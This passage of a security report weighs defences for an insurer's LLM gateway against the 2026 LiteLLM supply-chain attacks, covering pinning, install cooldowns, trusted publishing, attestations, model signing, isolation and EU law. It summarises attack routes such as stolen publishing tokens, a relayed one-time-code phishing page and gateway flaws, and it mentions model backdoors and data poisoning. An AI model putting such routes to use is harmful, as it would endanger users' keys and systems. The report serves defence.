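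PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known case of an attacker adding malicious files to an old release, but says nothing technical had prevented it. The rule wouldn't have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published new versions both times. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the limit yet, because it hasn't formally defined when a release is closed.

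Discussion of the rule began in January 2024 and stalled because some projects added files to old releases when a new version of Python came out. PyPI's staff restarted it after the March attacks and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages (about 0.4%) had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. That count didn't cover the rule's effect on test releases. In the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, maintainers complain that the limit also applies to PyPI's test site and breaks the jobs they use to rehearse a release.

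For the insurer, the main drawback of pinning is that someone has to keep updating the pins, or known flaws stay in place. Pinning also doesn't check whether a version is safe. An engineer who updated LiteLLM at noon UTC on 21 October would have pinned the malicious version, with a correct checksum.

Maintainers need to pin the tools in their release pipelines too. PyPI recommends identifying these tools by Git revision instead of by tag. Relying on tags let the malicious version of Trivy into LiteLLM's pipeline.

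### Waiting before installing new versions

An installer can also ignore any version published in the last few days, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown. PyPI gives three days as an example, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. GitHub, quoted in Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*, says this gets users past the period when most such attacks happen.

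The malicious releases of LiteLLM, Nx and Cline were all gone within about eight hours, so waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided them. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a service that holds back new PyPI packages for three days, told ITmedia that none of its users suffered harm in October. The company's claim is plausible because PyPI had withdrawn the package long before the three days were over.

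Security companies can discover malware even if everyone else waits to install new releases, because they can examine a package as soon as it appears, without using it in their own products. The March attack might have gone undiscovered if everyone had waited, since a researcher noticed it only because his computer crashed. But if TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* is right, several security companies spotted the October release within six minutes. PyPI took about another hour and a half to block it, and a waiting period protects users during that time.

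Waiting works less well against a patient attacker. Malware that stays inactive for its first two weeks would outlast the wait, although a scanner might still find the code. The developer of postmark-mcp published 15 harmless versions before the malicious one, so users who checked the package's age would have found nothing unusual.

### When waiting is more dangerous than updating

A waiting period before installing new versions also delays security fixes. Attackers began exploiting CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. A security expert quoted in the article said the attackers knew how LiteLLM was structured and went straight for its access keys.

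If a fix and its advisory come out together and attacks begin 36 hours later, a company that waits seven days to install updates is exposed for five and a half days. With a three-day wait it is exposed for a day and a half, and with a one-day wait it updates 12 hours before the attacks begin. LiteLLM released its fix before the advisory, which would have shortened the exposure, but the Langflow attacks started only 20 hours after disclosure.

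Companies can avoid most of this conflict by treating urgent fixes separately. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, already exempt security updates from the wait by default. The insurer could use the following rule:

1. Ordinary updates wait seven days.
2. If a public advisory names a version the insurer runs, and an attacker could reach the flaw in the insurer's system, an engineer installs the fix the same day.
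3. The engineer installs only the version named in the advisory, first compares it with the public source code, and tries it on an isolated machine with no real keys.
4. Until the fix is in place, the insurer turns off the vulnerable feature or takes the server off the internet.

A seven-day wait is longer than was needed to avoid the LiteLLM attacks, but the extra time does little harm if urgent fixes are exempt. The wait would also have covered the Amazon Q release, which AWS took six days to warn about.

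The third step is there because an attacker who controls a project could describe a malicious release as a security fix. The fourth is for cases like Langflow, whose first supposed fix didn't work. The fourth step can sometimes also remove the urgency of updating. For example, SC Media's article mentions a LiteLLM setting that closes the route to the SQL injection by turning off certain error logs, without any new code.

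The rule takes staff time because somebody has to read advisories every day and judge which of perhaps hundreds of known flaws matter. The insurer could start with software that strangers can reach or that holds keys, which puts the gateway near the top of the list.

In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry where it will first release fixes for the most severe flaws. It argues that AI agents can turn a public fix into instructions for an attack before most users have updated. It will publish each fix and its advisory later, to give organisations with access time to update (LiteLLM). Users without access have to wait longer, and someone with access could leak the fix or use it to work out how to attack them. But if nobody else knows about the flaw, users without access may still be better off than with a public fix they take weeks to install.

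### Publishing without permanent keys

A PyPI token normally works until somebody revokes it, so a thief can use it months later. With trusted publishing, the project instead tells PyPI which pipeline may publish its package. For each release, that pipeline proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires.

LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after March. If LiteLLM had used it earlier, the malicious scanner would have found no permanent PyPI token to copy. The scanner might still have requested a temporary token if it ran in the same job as the release, so maintainers also need to run scanning and publishing in separate jobs. Trusted publishing didn't help in October, because the attacker had taken over the pipeline that PyPI trusted.

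Maintainers' accounts also need protection. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes an attack on the package num2words in which a fake login page passed each maintainer's one-time code to PyPI a fraction of a second after they typed it. The attacker then created tokens and published two malicious versions. PyPI recommends hardware security keys, which don't work on a fake site.

### Attestations and signatures

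A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. To use one, the insurer has to check that the signature is valid and that the source named in the statement is the one it expected.

After March, LiteLLM planned to add such statements so that users could confirm a release came from LiteLLM (LiteLLM). That wouldn't have been enough in October, when the malicious release did come from LiteLLM's pipeline. But a program that checked the source named in the build records Help Net Security describes would have rejected the lookalike repository, while a person might have missed the extra hyphen.

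In March the attackers uploaded their files without using the pipeline, so the files would have had no attestation from it. A missing attestation would have been suspicious only if LiteLLM's genuine releases normally had one. LiteLLM hadn't yet adopted trusted publishing, which PyPI's attestations depend on, so a customer who required attestations would have had to reject every version of the package.

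Adoption is still limited. About 17% of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 had an attestation, according to PyPI's review of the year. This is a share of uploads, so it doesn't show how many of the insurer's packages have attestations or how many users check them.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, two days after the attack, so careful customers had reason to be suspicious of the new key. LiteLLM published the key's fingerprint for comparison only a week later. Since 15 November, it has signed releases without a stored key (LiteLLM). The pipeline instead gets a short-lived certificate tied to its identity, which leaves no permanent key to steal or replace. This method wouldn't have prevented the October attack either, because the genuine pipeline would still have signed the malicious release.

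Model signing applies the same idea to models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, supports a format in which the publisher makes a checksum of each of a model's files and signs the list. The signature covers the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. By checking a signature, the insurer would have detected a stranger who took over an abandoned name on Hugging Face, as long as it already knew which key to expect. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models comparable to PyPI's figure for packages.

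The insurer could also build the package from source code instead of installing the published version. This would have protected it in both attacks, because the malicious files were never in LiteLLM's public source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, treats such mismatches between source and package as a warning sign. But the insurer would have to build and maintain several hundred packages, and building from source wouldn't have helped with Amazon Q, where the attacker changed the source.

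### Isolation and narrow credentials

Some controls limit what an attacker can do after getting in. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz examined about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet in September 2026. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The researchers also found that an invented access token could open a session through the gateway's MCP feature (CVE-2026-59822), and they confirmed this on hundreds of public gateways. Another flaw (CVE-2026-59821) let a logged-in user run commands with full control of the server. An insurer that kept its gateway on a private network would have prevented outsiders from using any of these routes.

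The insurer also needs to restrict outgoing connections, because a malicious package can still send data out of a private network. A gateway has to reach its model providers and few other places. In both attacks, the malware sent stolen data to an address that imitated LiteLLM's, and a firewall with a list of approved addresses would have blocked the connection. Such a list is harder to maintain on an engineer's laptop, which connects to many sites.

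The gateway has to hold keys to work, so malware running on it can always read them. The insurer can make them less useful to a thief. It could give the gateway keys that only allow model calls, with a daily spending limit on each, which would prevent a bill of $1 million. Cloud logins that expire after an hour would usually be useless to someone who bought them a week later. Expiry would help less against the October malware, which could fetch new code every hour and steal each new login while the machine stayed infected.

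LiteLLM's experience shows the risk of broad, permanent credentials. The attacker used the master key 136 days after it leaked. If the key had expired after 90 days, it would have stopped working by late August. Jensen and Wang also note that the owner's token wasn't tied to a service account, an account with limited rights that a program uses in place of a person's. But a service that uses expiring keys stops when a key renewal fails.

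### Inventories of software and models

An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component in a system, including transitive dependencies. It helps a company find out quickly whether an attack has affected it, but doesn't block attacks. After March, LiteLLM published scripts that searched companies' GitHub and GitLab records for jobs that had installed the malicious versions (LiteLLM). A company with a complete inventory could have looked up whether it had installed them.

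The inventory has to cover past installations, including short-lived ones. If a test job installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 on 24 March and then deleted it, the malware would already have copied the job's passwords, but a list of what the claims assistant runs today wouldn't show the installation.

For each model, the insurer would record the publisher, exact revision, checksums, chat template, base model and any adapters. If researchers later found a backdoor in a base model, the insurer would know which of its systems might have inherited it.

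### What would have stopped the LiteLLM attacks

The table asks whether each control would have kept the malicious release from a user, or stopped the attacker from publishing it.

| Control | Who applies it | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with checksums | User | Yes; it protected LiteLLM's official image | Yes, unless the user updated during the attack |
| Three-day wait | User | Yes | Yes |
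| Building from public source | User | Yes | Yes |
| Pinning the pipeline's tools | Maintainer | Probably | No; the attacker didn't use a tool |
| Trusted publishing | Maintainer | Probably, with scanning in a separate job | No; LiteLLM already used it |
| Checking signatures | Both | No; LiteLLM began signing images afterwards | No; the signature was genuine |
| Checking provenance | Both | Only if genuine releases had attestations | Yes for the image, if the user compared the source's name |
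| Model signing | Both | No; the attack didn't involve a model | No; the attack didn't involve a model |
| Isolation | User | No, but it could have blocked the theft | No, but it could have blocked the theft |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Both | Probably, if LiteLLM had stored no permanent token | Probably; the attacker needed the old key and the owner's token |
| Inventory | User | No, but it would have sped up the clean-up | No, but it would have sped up the clean-up |

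A user could have avoided both attacks without LiteLLM's cooperation, either by pinning versions or by waiting before installing new releases. But the evidence for these two controls comes from attacks that people noticed within hours, and neither would do much against a malicious release that went unnoticed for months.

Most of the improvements LiteLLM made after the March attack addressed how the attackers got in. *What we are changing after October 21* discusses why those improvements didn't prevent the second attack. Several of them depended on GitHub settings that an organisation's owner could change. People also tend to relax controls that slow down urgent work, as LiteLLM had done with its office-laptop rule. LiteLLM has since announced a trial of a long-term-support version, which would normally receive fixes but no new features, and this may reduce the pressure to relax controls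 (LiteLLM).

### Who has to act under the law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places most duties on manufacturers, which include companies that sell software. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month later. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must take care in choosing third-party components, including open-source ones, and keep an inventory of at least their products' direct dependencies.

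Volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity have none of these duties. The act sets lighter duties for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop, but the act exempts them from fines. LiteLLM's maker sells an enterprise version, so it would probably count as a manufacturer if it offers that version in the EU. The October release also looks like a severe incident under the act, because the definition includes introducing malicious code.

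The insurer wouldn't be a manufacturer merely because it built an assistant for its own use, but it might have duties under the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. An amending law postponed the article, which would have applied from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported in July.

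The insurance uses on the act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. An assistant for household claims probably falls outside it, even though a manipulated one could cost the insurer a lot of money. Where the article applies, it places the duty on the provider of the finished system. The act also requires suppliers to sign agreements to help the provider comply, but it largely exempts people who publish free, open-source components, so an insurer can't expect a volunteer to do its security work.

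Government guidance is more demanding but isn't binding. In the supply chain section of its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the British government expects an organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other protections. It also expects organisations to evaluate a released model again before using it. *AI Data Security*, which American agencies published with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in 2025, recommends checksums, signatures and records of origin for training data. The insurer could apply both sets of guidance to its own files, but it can't check the origin of training data that a laboratory has never published.

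### The burden on unpaid maintainers

Trusted publishing, attestations and separate release jobs all take maintainers' time, and most maintainers aren't paid for it. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers out of its customers' subscriptions, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security practices. Tidelift had an interest in this result. Pay may also not fully explain the difference, since large projects are more likely both to attract funding and to have someone who knows about security.

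LiteLLM has the funding for a director of security and a bug bounty programme. It brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate the March attack, and has since had Veria Labs and Trail of Bits look for weaknesses in its gateway. The volunteer who maintains the insurer's invoice-reading package can't afford any of this. But the October attack still happened after much of LiteLLM's spending, because nobody had revoked one key.

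Registries can take over some of the work. PyPI's 14-day limit protects every project, and fewer than 1% of the popular ones would have had to change how they publish. PyPI also gives more weight to malware reports from trusted people, and enough of these reports can block a package automatically. Telnyx was blocked this way in March, though only after several hours.

PyPI has few people for this work, and 700 to 800 new projects arrive every day. Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, the two employees who wrote its account of the March attacks, also did most of the work on the 14-day limit. Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by large technology companies, supports both jobs.

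Pinning, waiting and isolation require no work from volunteers, so the insurer can use them for all of its packages. For the few packages that handle strangers' files or hold keys, it could pay the maintainer or have one of its engineers help with releases. An offer of help needs care, because a stranger who gains a maintainer's trust and then the right to publish is also a supply-chain risk. The insurer's engineer could review changes and write fixes without holding the publishing credentials.
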